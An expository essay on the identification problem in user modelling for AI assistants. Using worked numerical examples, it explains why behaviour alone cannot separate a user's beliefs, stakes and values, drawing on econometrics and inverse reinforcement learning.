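# Inferring a User's Expertise, Psychology and Values from Indirect Evidence: the Identification Problem in Human-AI Models

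## What has to be inferred about a user, and what identification means

User modelling means building a description of a person from what they do with a computer system. When the system is an AI assistant, most of the useful parts of the description cannot be observed, such as how much the person knows about the subject, how far they believe the assistant's answers, and how much a mistake would matter to them. Researchers and developers therefore infer them from indirect evidence such as survey answers, ratings, test results and choices. This evidence is often scarce and noisy, which is an ordinary statistical difficulty. A harder difficulty, which economists and statisticians call the identification problem, is that two quite different people can produce exactly the same evidence, however much of it there is.

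The user's *latent state* is the unobserved variable in a model of the user, and it has three components. *Expertise* is what the user knows and can do in the domain at hand without the assistant's help. *Psychology* is how the user perceives, remembers, forms beliefs and decides, including biases, attention and trust in the assistant. *Values* are what the user cares about, and how much, when comparing outcomes. A lawyer might copy an assistant's summary of a contract into a memo without opening the contract. The assistant's logs would look the same whether she knows this kind of contract so well that a glance at the summary is enough, believes (rightly or wrongly) that the assistant seldom errs, or doesn't care much about the memo.

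Attempts to infer such a state are older than today's language models. Microsoft Research began the Lumière project in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype for Excel that used a Bayesian network (a graph of variables joined by conditional probabilities) to infer which of about 40 problems a user was likely to have, given their actions, the state of the spreadsheet and the words of any query. The prototype also kept a lasting profile of the user's competency. The Office Assistant that Microsoft shipped in January 1997 dropped the profile and did not reason about competency. Developers have since returned to lasting records of the user. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial assistants as converging on persistent memory, with conversation, corrections and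 ratings as evidence in place of the clicks and pauses that Lumière used.

All of this evidence consists of *proxies*, observable quantities that depend on the latent state and also on other things. In Lumière, a pause after a burst of activity counted as a sign that the user would welcome help, but the network had to allow for users who paused because something unrelated had distracted them. Before building Lumière, the team had experts watch Excel users' screens from another room and type advice. When the advice was wrong, users often took it seriously and began to experiment with the features it mentioned. The experts read this as confirmation that they had guessed the goal correctly.

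Survey scores have the same weakness. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) scores expertise from 28 items. For each of seven data-science skills, they cover years of experience, self-rated confidence, and how often the person works with and without AI. Confidence and heavy use of AI tools both raise the score, though neither is expertise in the sense above. For ratings, Talebirad and colleagues distinguish a user's immediate rating of an answer from their later, reflective judgement of whether it did them any good. An assistant tuned to the immediate ratings can raise them without improving the later judgements.

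Inferring a user's state from proxies requires an account of how the state produces them. A *structural model* provides one by expressing the user's behaviour as a function of the latent state, the assistant's action and the circumstances. This lets one work out what the user would do if the assistant acted differently. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) uses separate symbols for the human state, the AI system, the way assistance reaches the person, the task conditions and the observed outcome, because a good result from a person with an assistant cannot be attributed to the person without further evidence.

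Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out a model of this kind. Their worker decides how often to hand a task to the AI and how much effort to spend verifying the result, and chooses so as to maximise

b × P(success) − ℓ × P(failure) − cost,

where b is the benefit of success and ℓ the loss from failure. In one version, verification with effort s catches an error with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where α is the worker's skill at checking. So α belongs to expertise, and b and ℓ belong to values. Near a threshold, a tiny difference in α can move a worker from one way of working to another, for instance from verifying the AI's output to accepting it as it comes. Among workers who accept everything, on the other hand, large differences in α leave no trace in behaviour. Values can be just as invisible. Since the two probabilities sum to one, the worker's choice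 depends on b and ℓ only through b + ℓ, and a person with b = 8 and ℓ = 6 acts exactly like a person with b = 14 and ℓ = 0. They might disagree about whether to take the task on at all, but that choice lies outside the model.

### Two users with the same record

A simpler case shows what can go wrong. An assistant gives an answer, and the user either accepts it unchecked or checks it. Checking takes effort c, and we assume it always catches an error. The user believes the answer is wrong with probability p, and would suffer a loss L, measured in the same units as c, if a wrong answer went through. Accepting unchecked has an expected loss of pL, so the user does it when pL is below c. The belief p is part of the user's psychology, and L comes from their values. Expertise would mainly affect c, since someone who knows the field checks faster. The example treats c as known, which makes the observer's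 task easier than it usually is.

User A thinks the assistant is wrong 2% of the time and would lose 50 from an error. User B thinks it is wrong 20% of the time and would lose 5. With c = 2, both accept.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of error, p | 2% | 20% |
| Loss if wrong, L | 50 | 5 |
| Expected loss from accepting, pL | 1 | 1 |
| Choice when checking costs 2 | accepts | accepts |
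| Checking cost at which the choice switches | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss once both believe the error rate is 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Choice then, when checking costs 2 | checks | accepts |

An observer who sees one acceptance at c = 2 learns only that pL is below 2. Suppose the observer can instead set the cost of checking, c, to any value over thousands of answers. Both users accept whenever c is above 1 and check whenever it is below 1. These choices show that pL is exactly 1 but nothing more about p or L, since a third user with p = 50% and L = 2 would make the same choices.

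Finer measurements of the same behaviour do not help either. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of having missed an error falls exponentially with time spent. If κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there, and R the cost of repairing it, the best checking time is

κ × ln( p(L − R) / κ )

whenever p(L − R) exceeds κ, and zero otherwise. An observer with a stopwatch would get a number of minutes instead of a yes or no, but belief and stakes still enter only as a product. With κ = 5 and R = 10 (all in minutes), a user who believes in a 10% error rate and stands to lose 600 checks for about 12 minutes. So does a user who believes in 1% and stands to lose 5,910.

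The same ambiguity affects published experiments. Lijo discusses a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants were given an AI model for a task chosen to lie just outside what the model did well. They finished faster than consultants without the model but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much, or they may have judged its error rate accurately but had little at stake, which is plausible in an experiment. The published data fit both explanations, which call for different remedies.

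### Identification and estimation

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, split statistical inference into two steps. The first goes from a finite sample to the probability distribution that generated it, and the second goes from that distribution to the parameters of the underlying behaviour. To study the second step alone, he assumed that the observer knew the distribution exactly, as if from unlimited data. His standard example was a market, where each observed price and quantity is the point at which a supply line and a demand line cross. When both lines shift at random, many different pairs of lines could produce the same distribution of points.

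A quantity is *identified* if, under the model's assumptions, unlimited data of a given kind would single out one value for it. Two states or models are *observationally equivalent* when they imply the same distribution of data, as users A and B do. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the definition on which statisticians roughly agree, which requires the mapping from parameter values to data distributions to be one-to-one. In the accept-or-check example, every pair with pL = 1 maps to the same record, so the mapping is not one-to-one.

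Estimation, which means computing a value from the sample in hand, comes after identification. Real users are inconsistent, so an observer of their choices would learn pL only approximately. A hundred times as many independent decisions would typically cut the standard error to a tenth. The estimate would approach pL = 1, but the uncertainty about p and L separately would not change. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, concludes more generally that a quantity that is not identified has no consistent estimator, meaning no procedure that is sure to approach the true value as the sample grows. A more capable AI model does not solve this problem. Talebirad and colleagues use information theory to make a related point. An assistant's action can carry no more information about the user's state than the history of observations does, so a better model may use that history better but adds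 no information about this particular user.

General knowledge about people can still narrow the answer, but it enters as an assumption, and the answer's accuracy depends on that assumption. Suppose the assistant's true error rate is 10%, and an analyst assumes that users know it. Then p = 10%, and pL = 1 gives L = 10 for both A and B. These estimates are precise but wrong, by a factor of five for A and two for B, and the analyst could not detect the mistake from the record.

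*Partial identification* means that the data narrow the unknown quantity to a set of values without singling out one. Lewbel calls this the identified set, made up of all the values that are observationally equivalent to the true one. Here it is the curve pL = 1. If outside knowledge puts the loss between 5 and 50, the belief must lie between 2% and 20%. That range is wide, but it excludes a user who thinks the assistant never errs.

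Separating p from L is one case of a more general problem, separating what people want from what they believe. Caplin (2021), in *Economic Data Engineering*, finds this problem behind applications as different as the economics of information, lifetime earnings and spending, and public policy. In *Data Engineering for Cognitive Economics* (2025), Caplin argues that standard choice data cannot identify imperfect information and mistakes, and that researchers have to design new kinds of data to do so, including for people who work with AI. Formal impossibility results show that the problem extends well beyond two-number examples.

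### When the assistant changes

Suppose the developers now add a notice to each answer giving the assistant's true error rate, 10%, and both users believe it. A's expected loss from accepting rises to 5, which is more than the loss of 2 from checking, so A starts to check. B's falls to 0.5, so B keeps accepting. The two users now behave differently, although their histories before the notice were identical.

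The notice also reveals that A had been trusting the assistant too much and B too little. A gains 3 per answer on average by checking (the true expected loss of 5 that checking avoids, minus 2 for the checking itself). B had so little at stake that accepting was right anyway, and a rule that forced everyone to check would leave B worse off by 1.5 per answer. From the old records alone, a developer worried about over-reliance could not tell which of the two needed protection.

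A purely predictive model, fitted to past records with no account of what produced them, would have worked well until then. The rule "Accepts when checking costs more than 1" is correct for both users, and an assistant that only has to predict their next click needs nothing else. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, compared such a rule to the relation between a car's throttle and its top speed on a flat, dry road. A driver can measure this relation accurately and use it to hold a given speed, but it may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes. According to Koopmans, knowing the distribution of the data is enough for prediction as long as the structural parameters stay the same between the observation and forecast periods. The notice changes p, but the old rule still predicts that A will accept.

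A structural model does better only if the data identify the parameters that the forecast needs. A developer could fit the correct rule to the old records, happen to pick p = 20% and L = 5 for user A, and get a wrong forecast despite a perfect fit. Sometimes, though, the identified set is enough. At an error rate of 10% and a checking cost of 2, anyone with L above 20 will check. If the developer has good grounds to put A's loss above 20, then every remaining point on the curve gives the same forecast.

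The developer could also make the change and fit a new predictive model afterwards. That is often reasonable where errors do little harm, but the developer learns about the harm only after users have suffered it, and has to start again at the next change. The developer may learn even less by waiting without changing anything. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) assumes, but does not show, that users learn the truth about the AI only when they verify its output, and that unverified use gives them a noisier signal biased towards optimism. This would plausibly apply to A, who never checks and so has little occasion to discover that 2% is too low.

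Telling the two users apart takes a different kind of evidence. In Koopmans's market, rainfall shifts the supply of a crop and leaves demand alone, so the moving supply line traces out the demand line. The notice similarly sets p to a known value, 10%, and leaves L alone. If the developer now varies the cost of checking again, A switches at 5 and B at 0.5, which gives L = 50 and L = 5. Dividing the old product of 1 by each L gives the users' original beliefs, 2% and 20%. (The developer could also ask users for p directly, but that method has its own errors.) The calculation assumes that users fully believe the notice and that it doesn't change their stakes. If A only half believes it and settles on 6%, A switches at 3, and the developer, still dividing by 10%, estimates A's loss at 30 instead of 50.

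## Deciding what the user's state contains

The accept-or-check example assumed that two quantities were unknown for each user, a believed error rate p and a loss L, and that the cost of checking was known. A different choice of unknowns would have changed what could be inferred from the record. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, lists six possible reasons for a single acceptance: high trust in the AI, time pressure, an earlier check, agreement with what the user already thought, a low value placed on the task, and no independent judgement. The paper is theoretical and has no data on how common each reason is, but all six are plausible, and a model with only p and L cannot easily represent them.

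Trust lowers p, and a low value placed on the task lowers L. A user who already agreed with the answer also has a low p, but it comes from their own view of the subject and may not extend to the next topic. Time pressure is part of the user's circumstances, since it ends with the deadline, and it has the same effect as making checking take more effort. The user who had checked earlier only appears to have accepted the answer unchecked, because the check is missing from the log. The user without independent judgement may suspect an error and care about it but could not find it by checking, so the example's assumption that checking always works is false for them.

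### Which components

Researchers who study how people read charts and other visualisations faced this choice before today's AI assistants existed. In *Towards a 3-Dimensional Model of Individual Cognitive Differences*, a 2012 workshop position paper, Peck, Yuksel and colleagues objected that studies of personality alone ignored differences in working memory, perceptual ability and experience. They proposed at least three dimensions. Cognitive traits, such as personality and spatial ability, stay constant while a person uses a system. Cognitive states, such as mental workload and emotion, can change from moment to moment. Experience and bias, which they treat as one dimension, cover what people have picked up from earlier problems and bring to similar ones.

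This division leaves out values. It gives two analysts with the same traits, workload and training the same description, even if one of them would lose her job over a misread chart. The omission may do little harm in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the task and decides what counts as success, but an assistant's users have their own stakes in the outcome.

Peck and colleagues combined experience and bias because the two are not independent. Experience protects people from some novices' mistakes but introduces others, such as giving too little weight to evidence against earlier findings. This seems a better reason to model experience as an influence on bias than to merge the two. Ru proposes a stricter test, for a different set of dimensions, in which a candidate counts as separate only if it answers a distinct question and could change while the others stay roughly the same. Experience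 and bias pass this test. Peck and colleagues mention an experiment in which a visualisation helped people avoid a statistical bias, presumably without making them more experienced. Separating the two is also useful to an assistant, which could give an explanation to a user who lacks knowledge but might need to show a biased user the contrary evidence first.

### Lasting or momentary

If a trait is whatever stays constant during the interaction, expertise is a trait in a ten-minute session but not over a year of work. *Survey on Individual Differences in Visualization* (Liu, Crouser and Ottley, 2020) uses a longer time frame. It reviews 29 publications and, for tractability, includes only characteristics that researchers believe to be stable throughout adulthood. This excludes workload, emotion and experience. In principle, a developer could measure such a stable trait once and use the result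 for years.

The findings on extraversion suggest that a trait measured this way may predict little. A study of 50 people found no relation between extraversion and performance in searching hierarchical displays. A follow-up with 106 people found that extraverts were faster. Later work by another group found no difference in time, but fewer errors among introverts. That group proposed that introverts spent longer understanding the problem before trying to solve it. If so, extraversion affects performance through a choice of strategy, and whether it looks like an advantage depends on whether the task rewards speed or accuracy.

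Some traits matter to some decisions. Peck and colleagues report a study of locus of control, the degree to which people feel they control events. Matching the layout of a hierarchical display to this trait improved completion times by up to 52% and accuracy by up to 28%, so a system that chooses layouts has a reason to store this trait. A momentary state is worth including when the system can detect it in time to act. Peck and colleagues also cite a study in which a system used brain imaging to track the user's mental state and adjusted the amount of automation in a robot navigation task accordingly.

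"Trust" can mean a lasting attitude or a momentary judgment. Ru separates a person's general trust in AI, ability and long-term goals from the uncertainty, effort and interest that arise within a task. In the accept-or-check example, p is a belief about one answer. Someone who trusts AI in general may still doubt this answer because it contradicts something they know. A model that follows users over many answers would need both a general level of trust and a p that can differ from it.

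### One number or several

A single score for expertise takes little storage and is easy to update, but it works only if every decision depends on the same combination of skills. Suppose a programmer already knows 90% of what an assistant would explain about Python and 10% of what it would explain about statistics. The average, 50%, is wrong for both. Separate scores fix this, but the assistant then starts each new domain with little or no evidence, unless it can use evidence from the others.

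It is harder to say whether a user's values carry over from one task to another. Someone who puts safety first when planning a family holiday may not do so when choosing investments. *CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning assistant that stores recurring patterns in a user's reasoning and, in a later task, offers a stored pattern for the user to review. The user therefore has to decide whether the pattern still applies, which takes some attention each time.

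CogInstrument also goes beyond a list of scores by representing the user's reasoning as a graph. The nodes are beliefs, constraints, preferences and factual assertions, and a link means that one node enables, restricts or determines another. Wang and colleagues give the example of a traveller who prefers budget hotels and later says she would pay more for verified cleanliness ratings. A program that keeps a list either stores two seemingly conflicting preferences or overwrites the old one. If it can link them, it can record that she prefers cheap hotels except where paying more buys verified cleanliness. Using only the list, a program could infer that her values have changed, whereas the graph suggests that they have not. In a study with 12 participants, the graph helped people inspect and revise their reasoning better than an ordinary chat interface did. This result is much stronger evidence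 that the graph is useful than that it accurately models how people think.

### Which way the arrows run

Links between the components of the state matter because users can act on their values only where they notice something, and expertise affects what they notice. Suppose that each of an assistant's drafts contains one error, and that a user corrects it if they notice it and care enough. A specialist notices every error but corrects only one in ten, while a novice notices only one in ten but corrects all of those, so both correct 10% of the errors. An analyst using a model in which values affect corrections but expertise does not would conclude that neither user cares much about accuracy. In fact the novice cares a great deal, and an assistant that relied on the analyst's conclusion might stop showing her the warnings she needs most.

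Yuan (2026), in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, makes the arrows the main part of the specification. The situation imposes constraints C, such as rules, scarce materials or missing information. The expert also has identity commitments I, which are fairly stable professional, cultural or ethical commitments. Where the constraints prevent the expert from honouring all of them, the result is a tension T. Experts resolve such tensions repeatedly, and the resolutions settle into values V, which guide the action A:

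T = f(C, I), V = g(T), A = h(V).

Yuan illustrates this with jade carving. A carver committed to expressive design interprets a crack as a natural feature to follow, while one committed to technical precision interprets it as a defect to remove. Yuan encoded these two personas and applied them to 12 kinds of stone (three degrees of cracking, two colour patterns and two shapes). The personas interpreted most of the stones differently, and their actions differed at 68% of the steps on average. Yuan rightly presents the exercise as an illustration rather than validation, since the two personas had opposed priorities from the start.

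Unlike a plain list of preferences, the proposal allows for experts who interpret the same facts differently. But its equations make action depend only on values, which Yuan describes as relatively stable across contexts, so a carver with stable values would have to treat every stone alike. In the carving example, Yuan lets the action depend directly on the stone, which amounts to adding an arrow from C to A.

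There is also an identification problem, because someone who watches a carver sees only the stones and the actions, and so learns at most how the whole chain from C to A behaves. Rescaling the tensions in any reversible way and undoing the rescaling inside g would leave every action unchanged. Evidence about tension would have to come from another source, perhaps interviews or asking carvers to think aloud. Despite its subject, the model also has no separate term for what the expert knows or can do, so a carver who would like to remove the crack but lacks the skill looks the same as one who treasures it.

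### States that a language model writes

*HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the user's state in words, whereas the other models use scores or equations. HumanLM is a language model that simulates how a particular person would respond to, say, a news video or a chat assistant's answer. The state has six dimensions: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and communication. Communication covers things like whether the person is direct or gives evidence. Value and stance are separate because someone who values honesty may still tell a child that Santa Claus is real.

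The obvious way to train such a simulator is to have it imitate people's actual responses. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, models trained in this way picked up users' tone but often took the opposite position. Another way is to reward each simulated response for its overall resemblance to the real one. But a response with the right emotion and the wrong stance can then earn about as much as one with the right stance and the wrong emotion, so the model gets little guidance on what to change. HumanLM's training therefore also scores the dimensions separately:

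1. For one dimension, the model writes several candidate states, such as "empathy towards victims".
2. A second language model, acting as judge, compares the candidates and scores each from 0 to 1 for consistency with what the person really wrote.
3. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring states more likely.

When the trained model simulates a response, it first reasons about the person's state in writing and then composes the response.

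On a benchmark of 216,000 responses from 26,000 people, HumanLM's responses scored 13.2% on average for agreement with the real ones. The best alternative scored 10.4%. It had similar training and also reasoned before responding, but had no separate scores for states. Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to write their own response to a Reddit post and compare it with responses from three models. HumanLM's was the most similar in 41.4% of cases, against 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two. Describing the state therefore seems to help predict what people write, although the predictions are still poor.

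The results do not show that the states are correct, because the judge compares each state only with the person's text, not with an independent measure of what the person felt or valued. If a user writes "Looks fine to me", trust and indifference explain it equally well, so a state describing either could score highly. The six dimensions also omit expertise, since "belief" covers what a person thinks is true, not whether they are right or could find out. They don't quantify how much the person cares about anything, either. Communication style is included because the model has to produce text, but an assistant that only decides when to warn a user might not need it.

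### Marschak's rule

These models serve such different purposes that it is hard to say in general which components a state should have. The economist Jacob Marschak suggested in 1953 that a model's purpose should decide what it contains. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, calls this principle Marschak's Maxim and states it as solving well-posed economic problems with minimal assumptions. An analyst can answer many policy questions with only certain combinations of the structural parameters, provided that the policy leaves those combinations unchanged. The combinations are often much easier to identify than the individual parameters. For a user model, the principle means including only what could change the decision that the model serves.

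Take an assistant that decides only whether to add an explanation to its answer. Let k be the chance that the user already knows what the explanation would contain, M the loss if they misunderstand the answer, and r the time it takes to read the explanation, with M and r in minutes. Assume that a user who lacks the background will misunderstand the bare answer, and that the explanation always prevents this. Then the assistant should explain when

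(1 − k) × M > r.

Without the explanation, a specialist with k = 90% and M = 60 and a beginner with k = 40% and M = 10 would each lose 6 minutes on average. If reading it takes 3 minutes, both should get it. The assistant needs only the product (1 − k) × M. The developer can estimate this product for a group of similar users, without knowing k or M, by adding the explanation to a random half of the answers and comparing how many minutes users lose to misunderstandings in each half.

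The assistant also no longer needs to distinguish between most of Ru's reasons for acceptance. A user who has checked the answer, or had already worked it out, probably has a high k. One who places little value on the task has a low M, and one in a hurry has a high r. All of these users are better off with the bare answer. A user without independent judgement probably needs the explanation. Trust alone makes no difference, because a trusting user may or may not understand the answer.

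### What each component costs

A model with more components needs more kinds of data. Suppose the developer of the accept-or-check assistant adds time pressure, as a factor that multiplies the felt cost of checking. User A, who believed the error rate was 2% and stood to lose 50, switched between accepting and checking at a cost of 1. A user with the same belief, a loss of 100 and a factor of 2 also switches at 1. The notice that distinguished A from B, by setting everyone's belief to 10%, does not distinguish these two users, because both then switch at 5. The developer has to vary the time pressure too. Without a deadline, A still switches at 5 and the other user switches at 10.

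The alternative to a new source of variation is a new proxy, which has its own drawbacks. A brain-imaging device can track mental workload, but few users of an office assistant would wear one. Asking people what they are thinking is easier, but Ru warns that questions during a task can change the thinking they are meant to record, and advises collecting the minimum evidence that separates a hypothesis from its plausible rivals. Wang and colleagues similarly limit CogInstrument to one clarifying question per turn, at most. It chooses the question by scoring patterns in the user's reasoning, with higher scores for those that are more uncertain, more central, less supported by evidence, and riskier to reuse.

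### What a small state leaves out

Heckman accepts that an analyst who follows the maxim can answer fewer questions. Suppose the developer of the explaining assistant adds a feature that checks each answer against its sources while the user waits for 2 minutes. Say that 10% of answers are wrong, that the check catches every error, and that an error takes up the same M minutes of the user's time as a misunderstanding. The check then saves the specialist 6 minutes on average and the beginner 1, so only the specialist should wait. The developer can't work this out from the stored product, which is 6 for both.

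Someone will at least notice that omission when they design the new feature. A worse omission can affect the very decision the model was built for. A student may want an explanation so that she can do the task alone next time, while the product measures only the minutes lost on the current task. If she can finish her tasks without explanations, the randomised comparison will favour leaving them out, and the assistant will slow her learning without any sign of a mistake in its data. Under Marschak's rule, her wish to learn belongs in the state because it changes the decision, but a developer can apply the rule only to components they have already thought of.

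The rule works best for a tool with one narrow function and an outcome measure that covers what its users care about. A general-purpose assistant makes so many kinds of decision that most components matter to at least one of them, and its developers cannot list the decisions in advance. They can still avoid some of the damage by keeping a component in the model without fixing its value. Since k cannot be below zero, a product of 6 means that M is at least 6 minutes, so the source check saves at least 0.6 minutes on average. This lower bound does not settle whether the check is worth a 2-minute wait, so the developer knows to collect evidence about M before switching the feature on.

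## Finding out what behaviour alone cannot reveal

Once a developer has decided what the user's state contains, the next step is to find out whether the available data could ever determine it. An assistant mostly records behaviour, and the ambiguity in the accept-or-check example also arises in models with many more unknowns and kinds of decision. How much an observer can infer from behaviour in these models depends on what the observer assumes about how people's wants lead to their actions.

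### Any values can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume almost nothing about how a person's values produce behaviour. They describe a person by two functions. The *reward function* R assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person values it. The *planner* p turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and limitations. The result is a *policy* π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the policy exactly, and so can predict every action and would learn nothing more by watching.

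The observer still cannot work out the reward function R. A planner may be any function from rewards to policies, including one that returns the policy π whatever the reward, so every reward function fits the behaviour with some planner.

Suppose a user accepts an assistant's short answers and checks its long ones. Perhaps she cares about accuracy and thinks that long answers contain more errors. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction supplies three degenerate explanations as well:

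| Planner | Reward for what she does | Reward for doing anything else | Advice to an assistant that wants to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Leave her habits alone |
| Perverse: picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Get her to do the opposite |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward | 0 | 0 | Nothing makes any difference to her |

All three predict her behaviour perfectly but lead to incompatible advice. An assistant cannot avoid this risk by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its regret (how far it falls short of the best it could have done) would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

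These explanations look contrived, and one might hope to exclude them by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that writes both out. For example, the shortest program for the user's policy might be 10,000 bits long.

1. Anyone who has a planner and reward that fit can produce the policy by applying one to the other. If the instruction to do so takes 50 bits, no fitting pair can be shorter than 9,950 bits, because the policy would then have a program shorter than its shortest.
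2. A program that already contains the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three degenerate pairs, for instance "reward 1 for whatever the policy does" and "pick the highest reward". If those lines take 100 bits, each degenerate pair is at most 10,100 bits long, so it is close to the minimum.
3. A realistic pair has to say how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes much more information than the policy contains, since judgements about what counts as a mistake differ between cultures, and even one person's judgements change with the order of the questions.

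The third step is a conjecture, as they acknowledge. If it is false, the realistic explanation might be the shortest, and a preference for simplicity could lead to it after all.

Another part of the result does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the realistic pair and have the planner reverse the signs back before using them, the behaviour stays the same and the program's length hardly changes. Simplicity therefore gives no useful reason to conclude that a user wants accurate work rather than that they want errors and are systematically bad at getting them.

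Opposite values can explain the same behaviour without a planner that sounds as absurd as the second user's. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will win. Both versions of Alice act sensibly on their beliefs, and in this situation their reward functions are exact opposites.

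The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as picking the highest number are short, because one could invent a language that writes the realistic pair as a single character. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the degenerate pairs. Watching the user in more environments does not exclude them either, because the planner can be different in each. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions.

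### When the observer knows how people choose

The most common such assumption is that the person uses a particular planner. In machine learning, *inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from actions, usually by assuming that the person chooses optimally or nearly so. Economists study almost the same problem as dynamic discrete choice. In both fields' models, today's action affects tomorrow's situation, and the person discounts a reward by a factor γ for each period of waiting.

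*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) assumes that a person picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ). Q is the action's immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to, discounted by a factor γ. A larger λ makes choices more random. Even if an observer knows λ, γ and how actions change the situation, the person's behaviour reveals only differences in Q between actions. It does not reveal how much of a difference comes from immediate reward and how much from future value.

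Users C and D are students who each evening either solve a practice problem or ask the assistant for the solution. Solving takes effort that both value at −6. They can follow the next day's lecture only if they solved the problem. User C values following a lecture at 10. User D doesn't care about lectures but enjoys solving problems and values that at 9. With γ = 0.9, following tomorrow's lecture is worth 9 to C today.

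| | User C | User D |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of solving | 0 | 9 |
| Value today of following tomorrow's lecture | 9 | 0 |
| Effort of solving | −6 | −6 |
| Advantage of solving over asking | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of solving, with λ = 3 | 73% | 73% |

The two students behave alike every evening, whether or not they followed that day's lecture. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward functions which fit a given policy are exactly those of the form

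f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where s is the present situation, a the action, s′ the next situation and E an average over what may happen. The function v gives the total value of being in a situation, from then on. The policy puts no restriction on it at all. For C, v is 10 higher on days when she can follow the lecture, and for D it is the same on all days.

The policy supplies too few numbers to determine every reward. With n situations and k actions, there are nk rewards to find but only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each situation sum to one. In the student example, there are four rewards and two independent probabilities, so two numbers are missing. One is a constant added to every reward, which is harmless because it never affects a choice. The other is how much the student values following a lecture. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement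 Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite lists of situations and actions, so the ambiguity does not come from the simplicity of such examples.

Economists reached a similar conclusion two decades earlier. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) studied what observers can learn from a short record of many people's choices and derived exactly what such data leave undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits both groups with the same theorem, that behaviour fixes the reward only up to a "potential", a number attached to each situation that enters as v does above.

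Analysts often remove the ambiguity with a *normalisation*, a convention that fixes a quantity the data do not determine. A standard one in economics sets the reward of one action to zero in every situation. If the analyst chooses asking the assistant as that action, they will conclude that the student is user D, even when the student is user C. Some popular machine-learning methods would give the same answer because, according to Cao and colleagues, they tacitly rely on the assumption that the person considers only the immediate reward.

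Either convention is harmless if the assistant only needs to predict how many problems the student will solve next week. The choice matters if the developers want to add a briefing before each lecture that lets every student follow it. C would then gain nothing from solving a problem, which would still take an effort of 6, so her chance of solving it would fall to 12%. D's would stay at 73%, so a developer who had chosen D by convention would expect the briefing to leave practice unchanged.

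### More environments and other discount rates

The briefing would also reveal which student is which. Cao and colleagues proved this more generally. Suppose an observer sees the policies of two people who share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or in the consequences of their actions, or the policies of one person before and after such a change. The two policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant if any other change to the shared rewards would alter at least one of the policies. Two students with C's values and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 would satisfy this condition. At 0.5, a student with C's values would solve problems 42% of the time, whereas one with D's values would still solve them 73% of the time.

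The theorem again assumes that the policies are known exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that with real data, small errors can grow large if the two cases are too similar. If the second discount factor were 0.88, a student with C's values would solve 72% of the problems, and an observer would need thousands of evenings to reliably distinguish that from 73%.

The discount factor is also part of the user's psychology, and the observer doesn't know it. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) recall an older result that choices cannot determine both the discount factor and the rewards without further restrictions. C might discount by 0.5 a day and value a lecture at 18, which makes tomorrow's lecture worth 9, the same as if she discounted by 0.9 and valued it at 10. The briefing cannot distinguish these cases, since it shows only that the 9 comes from the lecture. Postponing the lecture by another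 day would distinguish them, because its value today would be 8.1 if she discounts by 0.9 and 4.5 if she discounts by 0.5.

This step relies on what economists call an exclusion restriction, the assumption that something changes an action's future consequences but not its immediate reward. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) shows that such a restriction generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, not to the single value many had supposed. Modelling people who give extra weight to the present takes two discount parameters, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that at least two restrictions are needed to identify them.

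Rewards can also be ambiguous when they depend on how an action turns out. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time. One user gains 2 from accepting a right answer and loses 8 from accepting a wrong one, for an average gain of 1. Another gains 1 either way, because she only wants something to hand in. They behave alike until an update lowers the assistant's accuracy to 70%. Accepting is then worth −1 on average to the first user and still 1 to the second.

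Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this change of reward a redistribution. They prove that wherever the probabilities of outcomes change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any average reward in the new environment. They also show that how much behaviour reveals about the reward depends on the assumed planner. Behaviour determines the reward up to redistributions and potentials if the person chooses at random in the way Cao and colleagues assume. If the person always takes the best action, the observer learns which action is best but not by how much, so many more reward functions fit.

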